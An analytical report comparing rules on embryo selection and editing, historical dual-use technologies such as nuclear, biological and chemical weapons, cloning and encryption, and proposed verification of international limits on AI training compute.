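British clinics may not select embryos for predicted intelligence, but some patients get round the rule. After a clinic tests the embryos for a permitted reason, such as counting their chromosomes, the patients use data-protection law to request the raw genetic data. They send it to a company abroad, which scores the embryos for intelligence. The *Guardian* reported in December 2025 that patients were doing this through Herasight, an American company that charged up to $50,000.

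The clinic is still not allowed to choose an embryo because of its score. But patients with several healthy embryos can ask for a particular one without giving their real reason. The experiment by Awad and colleagues suggests that many would act on a score once they had seen it, so a rule that lets patients see the scores and forbids only their use is likely to be weak.

In *Embryo testing*, Ilic (2026) asks where to draw the line now that technology can reveal more about embryos than is clinically useful. Parliament could stop clinics from releasing raw data, but patients may want it for medical reasons, such as a second opinion on an inherited disease. The British rule still stops clinics from advertising intelligence scores and makes those scores expensive and inconvenient to get. Nobody has published a reliable count of the patients who get them anyway.

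### He Jiankui

The best-known violation of the rules on embryo editing was the work of one scientist, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos to resist the virus. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019. The edits had little medical purpose, since clinics can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm.

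He Jiankui had told several American scientists about his plans. Some tried to dissuade him, but none warned the public. After he announced the births in November 2018, more than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment in an open letter. David Baltimore, who chaired the genome-editing summit where He spoke, called it "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community".

He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). The court also convicted two of his colleagues. China had guidelines against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo but no specific criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged the three with practising medicine illegally. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

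The court that convicted He Jiankui found that he had forged ethics documents and acted for fame and profit. Only one scientist could be the first to produce an edited baby. A second would get less fame and would know that the first had gone to prison. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos, but the Russian health ministry called this premature, and he has not reported a pregnancy. Nobody has publicly confirmed the birth of another edited child.

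### Start-ups that want to edit embryos

At least two American companies, Origin Genomics in New York and Preventive in San Francisco, are working towards gene-edited babies. Neither can lawfully start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the United States while Congress keeps its condition on the FDA's budget. NPR reports that Origin tests gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos and on cells that carry disease mutations.

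Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who invested in Origin, gave it three embryos. Nicole has an inherited condition that causes growths in the bowel, which can become cancerous. Each of their embryos has a 50% chance of inheriting it, so the chance that none of three embryos would be healthy is one in eight (0.5³). Several rounds of IVF produced one healthy embryo, and the pregnancy ended in miscarriage. For a couple in that position, editing could turn an affected embryo into a usable one.

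Origin's chief executive, Cathy Tie, says she wants only to prevent disease. But Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, says the start-ups are "really in the business of embryo — and thus ultimately baby — improvement". Intelligence would be a hard first target for editing. If each edit added a quarter of an IQ point, a laboratory would need 28 successful edits in one embryo to match the 7-point gain that Nucleus claims for embryo selection.

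The companies have a commercial reason to obey the law while they try to change it. An injured child would make Congress much harder to persuade and would damage careful companies as well as the careless one. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, fears that Origin is moving too fast and could set back the whole field.

A company could also go abroad. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive had looked into working in countries that allow embryo editing, including the United Arab Emirates. The company said it would not proceed unless research showed that editing was safe. R. Alta Charo, a professor emerita of law and bioethics, told NPR that she was very concerned about "genome-editing tourism".

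### Comparing strict and lax rules

Researchers could test how well the British rule works by comparing the share of IVF patients in Britain and the United States who obtain intelligence scores for their embryos. British clinics could count requests for raw data, and American companies could publish their sales. The rule would be having little effect if British patients bought scores nearly as often as Americans with similar incomes, but would be working despite the loophole if they bought far fewer.

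Researchers studying stimulants could ask students the same randomised-response questions in countries with similar universities but different drug laws. To separate rivalry from other motives, they could also compare students who compete for a fixed number of places with students who only have to meet a fixed standard. Higher use in the first group, after allowing for workload, would suggest that people take the drugs because of their competitors.

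The test of a ban on embryo editing is whether more children are born from edited embryos where the ban applies. No cases have been confirmed since 2019, which is encouraging, but clinics and families would both have reason to keep such a birth secret. Births in countries that permit editing would have to be considered separately. If most of the parents had travelled from countries that ban it, the bans would have moved the practice abroad without preventing it.

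## What earlier dual-use technologies show

Rules on frontier AI are only a few years old, and laboratories have had a practical tool for editing embryos for little more than a decade. Scientists and governments have a longer record of trying to restrain other dual-use technologies: nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, recombinant DNA, human cloning and encryption. In each case, somebody stood to gain by ignoring the rules.

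### Nuclear weapons

Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, persuaded colleagues to withhold sensitive results so that Germany would not learn of them. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of a study by Katja Grace, says this effort largely ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Several powers then started weapons programmes. Joliot-Curie broke no law by publishing, and scientists get credit for publishing first. Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that project was far behind the American one for other reasons.

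In March 1946 a group of American experts that included J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed a United Nations authority to control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The group did not think inspections would be enough. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would be left defenceless if the system collapsed.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the UN that June. As *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes, his plan would have removed the veto on atomic matters and punished violators swiftly. It would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until the last stage. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only its scientific progress and its uranium supplies to bargain with, and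 would have to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order by requiring the United States to destroy its bombs within three months. It also left each country to punish its own violators.

Ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan in December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

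Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. Stalin wanted his own weapon regardless, and many American officials saw little need for a deal because they doubted Soviet technical ability and expected their own monopoly to last for years.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons while they negotiated disarmament. Other members agreed not to build nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that such a treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop anyone else from getting nuclear weapons.

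Countries with dangerous neighbours had the most to gain by staying out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or cheating on it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret programme while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

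Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there could be 15 to 25 by the 1970s, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty looks fairly successful. It deserves only part of the credit, because American protection gave West Germany, Japan and other allies less reason to build their own weapons. The treaty also did little to restrain the countries that already had them. The world's stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000 warheads.

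### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. It lets members keep them for vaccines and other peaceful work, so the same fermenter may be legal or illegal depending on its owner's intentions. The convention does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the power to veto an investigation.

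The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. By cheating, the Soviet military could get a weapon its main rivals had given up. Ken Alibek, one of Biopreparat's senior managers, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991 and found no evidence that they were.

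In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade the American government to give up biological weapons, at first found that explanation plausible. He later led a team that interviewed families in the city, mapped where the victims had been, and found that they had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The team published its results in 1994, fifteen years after the leak and two years after President Yeltsin had acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme.

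Professional ethics did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading molecular biologist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, promoted the use of genetic engineering in weapons, and prominent scientists ran the programme's institutes. A defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, revealed much of the programme to Britain in 1989.

Negotiators spent more than six years on a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the plan in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The convention still has no inspectors. Even so, no country is known to have used germs on a large scale in war since 1972. One likely reason is that germs work slowly and can infect the attacker's own troops.

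### Chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas in war but let countries keep it. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s and killed thousands of Kurds with it in Halabja in 1988. Other governments did little to punish Iraq.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, also bans possession. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them under the supervision of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The inspectors also visit commercial factories, because some chemicals with ordinary uses can be made into weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. American chemical manufacturers advised the negotiators and supported the treaty. They had a commercial reason to support it, since members may not trade certain chemicals with non-members.

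Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. The large military powers gave up rather little, because masks and suits protect trained soldiers, old shells leak, and both Russia and the United States had more effective weapons.

A government has a stronger incentive to use chemical weapons when it is fighting rebels who have no masks. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, many of them civilians. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention a few weeks later, under threat of American air strikes, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it had not declared everything. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. Russia used its veto to end a separate UN investigation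 that year. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for using chemical weapons.

In 2017, inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons. Less than six months later, somebody used a Soviet-designed nerve agent against a former spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. A few grams are enough for an assassination, and no inspectors could expect to find so small an amount.

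### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The group planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria next, but Berg stopped after another scientist, Bob Pollack, warned of the danger.

In July 1974, a committee led by Berg asked for a voluntary pause on some experiments. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that every scientist observed it, although several Nobel laureates came to criticise the process. In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar ended the pause, matched precautions to the apparent risk of each kind of experiment, and postponed the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made these precautions a condition of its grants, so a scientist who ignored them could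 lose funding.

Research teams had a reason to ignore the NIH guidelines, because whoever finished first had the most to gain. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing a Harvard group to copy the rat insulin gene, and used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the product and repeated the work. The next year the Harvard group flew to Porton Down, a British military site, because the guidelines required maximum containment for human genes and the group had no such laboratory at home. Genentech, then a two-year-old company, beat its academic rivals to human insulin by building the gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines did not restrict.

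Companies did not have to follow the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, but Grace found that they did. An accident could have led to lawsuits, and scientists feared that Congress would legislate if they did not regulate themselves. They also left weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda of the Asilomar conference. At about that time, Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, was taking up the same techniques.

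The accidents scientists feared proved close to non-existent, and the NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years. So the case shows that scientists can agree to stop for a few months, but not that their precautions would have prevented a disaster. The weakened bacteria they developed for safety turned out to be hardier than they thought. Grace imagines organisms that escape about once a month, and precautions that halve the rate. Those precautions would be well worth taking if the organisms caused stomach aches, but if a single escape could destroy civilisation, they would delay that by only about a month.

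### Human reproductive cloning

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. They had cloned her by replacing the nucleus of an egg with one from an adult sheep's cell, and she was the only live lamb from 277 such eggs. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning. Britain banned cloning to produce a child in 2001, and dozens of other countries have similar laws. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005, by 84 votes to 34. The United States has no federal ban, although several states have their own, and the FDA says that anyone who tried to clone a person would need its permission.

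An infertile couple might turn to cloning to have a genetically related child, and a doctor might attempt it to become famous. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl in December 2002 but never let independent scientists test her. The fertility specialist Panayiotis Zavos said in 2009 that he had transferred cloned embryos to four women and that none had a viable pregnancy. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human.

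### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Both banks and spies need it. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and, on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), restricted its export so that American intelligence could keep reading foreign messages. For most of the 1990s, companies could easily export encryption software only if it used short keys, typically 40 bits.

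A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found one such key in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The same computers would have needed 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as long to search all 128-bit keys as to search all 40-bit keys. American companies could legally sell 128-bit encryption in the United States.

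US export controls on encryption helped foreign competitors, so American software companies stood to gain from getting them changed. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, for free, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. The rules did not cover printed books, so supporters later published the program's code on paper, shipped it to Europe and scanned it back into computers. By 1999 a team at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. That year an appeals court ruled that encryption code was protected speech, though it later withdrew the opinion. The government dropped most of its restrictions in January 2000.

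The controls were of some use to the people who made them, since they probably kept much foreign internet traffic readable for some years. But they also did lasting damage, because programmers never removed the old export-grade keys, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many web servers into using them.

### A comparison

The ratings below are rough judgements. A lawful substitute is a legal way to get much of what the forbidden technology offers.

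| | Incentive to break the rule | Parties able to break it | Visibility of violations | Lawful substitute | Rule-makers from the field | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (1968 treaty) | Strong for a threatened state | Dozens of states | High for tests, lower for factories | An ally's protection; civilian nuclear power | Few | Nine nuclear states |
| Biological weapons | Moderate | Many states | Very low | Other weapons | Few | Vast Soviet violation |
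| Chemical weapons | Weak for strong armies, stronger against civilians | Many states | Fairly high | Other weapons | Some, from industry | Declared stocks gone, some use |
| Recombinant DNA | Moderate | Many laboratories | Fairly high, since scientists publish | Safer experiments | Nearly all | Wide compliance, then relaxation |
| Human cloning | Weak | Few laboratories | Low | IVF, donor eggs and sperm | Some | No confirmed birth |
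| Encryption | Strong | Thousands of programmers | High for products, low for copies | Only weak encryption | Government codebreakers | Rule largely abandoned |

Rules worked best where people gained little by breaking them or had an adequate substitute for what the rules restricted. A state under American protection could do without nuclear weapons, and a laboratory could run a safer experiment, but a bank in Paris had no substitute for strong encryption.

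The visibility of violations mattered less consistently. Secrecy helped the Soviet Union violate the ban on biological weapons for two decades. But strong encryption spread openly, and news organizations widely reported Syria's chemical attacks. A visible violation matters only if somebody is able and willing to punish it. American prosecutors had no power over a programmer in Finland, and Russia protected Syria at the UN.

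The number of parties able to make a technology is also not a very good predictor of whether governing it will succeed. Many states could make chemical weapons, and nearly all of them gave up the right to do so.

Having rule-makers from the field may help, but recombinant DNA is the only clear example in the table. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found that cases of self-governance were rare and identified only six that resembled AI development, including Szilárd's secrecy campaign and Asilomar. Self-governance was more likely when the field was small, the risk was salient, respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals supported it, and the government looked ready to step in. More than 1,100 employees signed a single letter in July, which suggests that AI is no longer a small field.

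The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention are the closest thing here to an experiment, because they cover similar weapons and largely the same countries, and only the chemical convention has inspectors. But governments signed it after the Cold War, when they trusted each other more, and chemical arsenals are bulkier than germ cultures and easier to find. Nobody can tell how much of the difference in the treaties' results was due to inspection.

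Six cases are also too few to rule out luck. Suppose three of the six counted as successes, and that a feature with no effect on success happened to be present in three cases. There are 20 ways to choose three cases out of six, so the feature would match the successes perfectly one time in 20. With five such features, all independent of one another, the chance that at least one would match perfectly is

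1 − (19/20)⁵ ≈ 23%.

A looser match, which is all this table offers, is much more likely to be luck.

### What scholars do with the nuclear analogy

Most of the literature on AI and earlier technologies concerns nuclear weapons. Hatz sorts the 43 works she reviewed into four groups, covering early attempts at control, military strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. She argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows what to avoid and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Knowing that a nuclear policy would plainly fail for AI is also useful.

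The reviewed works best support the third use. Baruch's plan failed, but it showed that a government with a monopoly on a decisive weapon could offer, at least on paper, to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the offer to the shock of the bomb and the recent war. They also warn that some supporters were cynical, because Baruch's team backed control only as long as the United States had to sacrifice little.

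However, Hatz's review included only works that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations for AI. Scholars who thought the analogy worthless would have had little reason to write such a work, so the review cannot show how often the comparison is justified, though it is a good guide to how people use it.

Zaidi and Dafoe call their case a single observation whose outcome one large shock could have changed, so they look for lessons in how officials reasoned rather than in the final failure. They also list ways AI differs from nuclear technology: private companies lead its development, its civilian uses are far more valuable, and the world has seen no AI disaster like Hiroshima. More bombs add little once a country is certain it can retaliate, but AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. In 2021 they also described AI as more open than early nuclear work, but that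 contrast has weakened because leading developers now rarely publish how they train their models.

### Missing cases

All six cases were included because they are famous, which is a poor way to choose a sample. People are more likely to remember a treaty that a superpower broke or a conference that made the newspapers than a technology that a few engineers considered and quietly dropped, or a rule so weak that nobody noticed its failure.

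In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who studied AI governance at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, even though many people at the time thought them inevitable. He has listed about 160 possible cases, though he says many of them need much more investigation.

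His list is good evidence against the claim that people always build whatever offers an advantage. It cannot show how common restraint is, because that depends on how many technologies people were tempted to build. If there were 200, people held back in 80% of cases (160/200), but if there were 20,000, they held back in 0.8%.

A list of restrained technologies may also include many that nobody wanted very much. Similarly, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that countries keep most of their treaties partly because most treaties require little that the countries would not have done anyway. High compliance may therefore reflect what governments agreed to more than how well agreements work.

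The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter definition that deals with part of this problem. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The project's largest candidate is geoengineering, which would deliberately cool the planet, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value at stake at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

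That figure is for the whole world. A country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone else but take most of the blame for any drought that followed, so its incentive to act alone is much smaller than the total. An AI company, by contrast, keeps the revenue from its models.

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Challenge trials suggest that restraint is not always wise. The first one for covid-19 began in March 2021, after regulators had authorised several vaccines, and an earlier trial might have saved lives.

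Some of today's apparent successes may also involve violations that nobody has found. This table, compiled in 1978, would probably have listed biological weapons as a success for a treaty without inspectors, because the anthrax leak had not yet happened and the defectors had not yet come forward.

A fairer test would start with technologies that experts considered both valuable and dangerous before anyone knew what would happen to them. For example, researchers could follow every item on a government's 1970 export-control list. This would leave out technologies nobody had thought of by then, but it would include the failures and dull cases along with the famous ones.

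### Whether the cloning ban did anything

Low demand is most plausible as an alternative explanation in the case of human cloning. Most people who want a child can have one without cloning, and a cloned child would gain no obvious advantage over classmates. A clone of a gifted scientist would have the same genes but a different upbringing, and the parents would have to wait decades to see the result.

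Cloning is also unsafe. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported that they had transferred 79 monkey embryos cloned from fetal cells to 21 surrogates and got two healthy babies. At that rate a doctor would need about ten women for each birth, and most of them would never become pregnant. When the team used cells from adult monkeys, as copying a living person would require, both newborns died within hours or days.

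The absence of a confirmed birth therefore says little about whether the bans work. Suppose the chance of seeing no confirmed birth by now would be 95% if the bans were effective, and 90% if the bans did nothing and hardly anyone wanted a clone. Somebody who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should then give the first a probability of

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

Twenty-nine years without a cloned child would have moved that person by about one percentage point.

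Animals make a better comparison, because many breeders face no ban. An American company clones pet dogs for about $50,000. In polo, where a fast and obedient horse wins matches, the Argentine player Adolfo Cambiaso won his country's most important tournament in 2016 on six clones of the same mare. Thoroughbred registries refuse clones, and none race. Racehorse owners have as much reason as polo players to want fast animals, so the rule does appear to matter here. But it is easy to enforce, because registries already use DNA to check a foal's parents and unregistered horses cannot race.

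The evidence suggests that human cloning is rare mainly because few people want to do it, and that competition would make it more common if clones had an advantage. The bans may still discourage the occasional doctor who wants to be the first to do it.

### Where AI and enhancement fit

On the same features, AI and enhancement divide into several quite different cases.

| | Incentive to break a rule | Parties able to break it | Visibility of violations | Lawful substitute | Rule-makers from the field |
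|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Very strong | A few companies and states | High for data centres, low for what they train | Older or narrower models | Some |
| Copying a released model | Strong | Anyone with enough hardware | Very low | Paying for access to a supervised model | Some |
| Stimulants for healthy people | Modest | Millions of users | Very low | Coffee, sleep | Doctors |
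| Selecting embryos for intelligence | Modest | Many clinics, a few testing companies | High for advertising, low for parents' reasons | Schooling | Some |
| Editing embryos | Weak for now | Few laboratories | Low after the birth | Testing embryos for disease | Some |

Training a frontier model is like making a nuclear bomb in that both require rare equipment and large sites. Copying a finished model is more like copying the encryption program PGP. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, notes the same difference and thinks treaties may be too slow for models that can spread so easily. The encryption case suggests that this is right for models whose developers have already published them, but it doesn't show what a treaty could do before a model exists.

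Advocates of a treaty tend to cite the more encouraging precedents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for a way to halt large training runs and names the nuclear and chemical treaties and the Wassenaar Arrangement as models. About 40 countries use Wassenaar to coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. In 1998 its members agreed to restrict mass-market encryption products with keys longer than 64 bits, but they dropped the limit two years later.

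The nuclear treaty is also a better precedent for limiting the spread of a technology than for restraining the countries that lead in it. It stopped most countries from joining the arms race, but the United States and the Soviet Union continued it. A similar AI treaty might keep dangerous models away from smaller states and private groups while American and Chinese developers kept building them. The precedents for restraining the leaders are the Baruch Plan, which failed, and later agreements between superpowers that could already destroy each other.

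Stimulants share the features that made controls on encryption fail, except for the strong incentive. Their use is therefore likely to be steady and moderate, with little effect from either law or professional advice.

Embryo editing most resembles human cloning, because few laboratories could do it and nearly all couples have a safer alternative. But He Jiankui's experiment produced three children, and no human birth from cloning has been confirmed. Editing also has more promise, because an edited child could in principle surpass both parents, while a clone can only copy an existing person. If editing ever greatly improved children's prospects, the absence of confirmed human cloning would be a poor guide to whether parents would choose editing.

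## Whether violations can be detected and stopped

Much of the disagreement about governing AI and enhancement is about enforcement, because a rule that nobody can check restrains only people who would have followed it anyway. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence need inspectors who could find a secret project before it succeeded. Vinge thought somebody would always build superintelligence first despite a ban, which is far more likely if inspectors cannot find such a project. The plan to restrain AI while enhanced children grow up needs inspections that work for decades.

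Enforcement is easiest where an activity has a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input, supplier or licensed person it depends on. A government can then watch a few factories or clinics instead of the whole population. But inspectors must also be able to recognise a violation, and the chokepoint must last as long as the rule.

### Chips and electricity

Advanced chips are the chokepoint for frontier AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that goes with them. Inspectors could therefore count new chips as they left a handful of factories.

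Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. Tracing a chip to its owner also does not reveal where it is.

High electricity use can reveal large data centres. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts day and night, and its cooling equipment is visible from space. A site with a million would need about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings and are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten also accept that a determined government might hide a fairly large site.

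### What a treaty would check

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving every powerful chip an identifier at the factory and recording its owner, location and declared use in a central registry. Cloud companies would check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Auditors would compare the registry with the chips they find in each building.

Four MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ operations, including any new run the size of DeepSeek V3's, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The United States and China would lead the council in charge. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building.

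An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of full speed, 16 of them would reach the banned level in

10²⁴ / (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, so the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could not train a banned model quickly.

Inspectors in a monitored building would have to tell whether its chips were training a new model or running an existing one, which the treaty would allow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests installing cameras to check that nobody adds, removes or alters chips. Inspectors would also need evidence of what the chips had been doing. Developers in the EU already have to notify the European Commission when a model crosses the EU's compute threshold, and a treaty could require a much fuller declaration.

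Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, discuss checking such declarations by repeating parts of the work. A company would save its model at regular intervals during training, and inspectors would pick some intervals at random and redo the calculation on a computer that both sides trusted. If the company had misreported 5% of the intervals, checking 60 would expose at least one false report with a probability of

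1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

Power meters could then show whether the declared work accounted for all the computing in the building.

Much of the equipment for detecting violations does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues list six sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need little preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain. People will probably be able to circumvent the technical methods until researchers have developed and tested them much further. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, offers only a schematic design for a device to record the data entering and leaving a cluster. Site inspections need no new technology, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide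 continuous monitoring (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

Someone also has to respond to a violation. Under the MIRI draft, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could disrupt a project if those failed. That might work against a small country, but no other state could easily punish the United States or China. The main deterrent for each would be the prospect of the other resuming training too.

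### Practising on exports

American export controls already require some similar checks. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, looked for methods that officials, exporters or auditors could introduce within about a year. In one of these, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most

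200,000 × 0.005 / 2 = 500 kilometres

away. With several servers, officials could often tell which country a chip was in without entering the building. The method says little about chips still in transit or storage, and nothing about what a chip is being used for. Nvidia recently announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify where its chips are, Lau and colleagues report.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want exporters and accredited private auditors to do much of the checking. In-person inspections are more reliable than paperwork, but they can also fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme included deceiving inspectors.

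Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export checks could serve as a test for a future treaty. The checks would be a better test of the technology than of whether governments would accept inspections. The United States now checks what foreigners do with American chips, but under a treaty it would have to let Chinese inspectors check American data centres, perhaps including military ones.

### How fast a threshold decays

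Compute thresholds cover less each year as training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimated from models released up to 2023 that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, which is close to a threefold fall each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. The 16-chip limit would weaken just as fast, because work that takes those chips five years now would by then take them less than seven months.

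Newer estimates of how quickly the training compute needed for a given AI capability falls vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year for models from 2023 to 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found yearly factors between 2 and 400, with a median of about 10, but described its method as quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

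| Yearly fall in computation needed | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10²⁴ operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 50 times | 4 × 10²² | 1.2 years |

*A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today*

Someone with a small cluster may be able to do less than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as computation grows. Epoch AI's post adds that much of the improvement may come from better training data, including text written by other models. If the best of those models come from large training runs, halting such runs might slow the decay.

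However, a limit on chips would not stop researchers from finding better methods. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated that researchers could have developed half of them with at most eight H100s. This is why the MIRI draft would restrict some AI research as well as large training runs.

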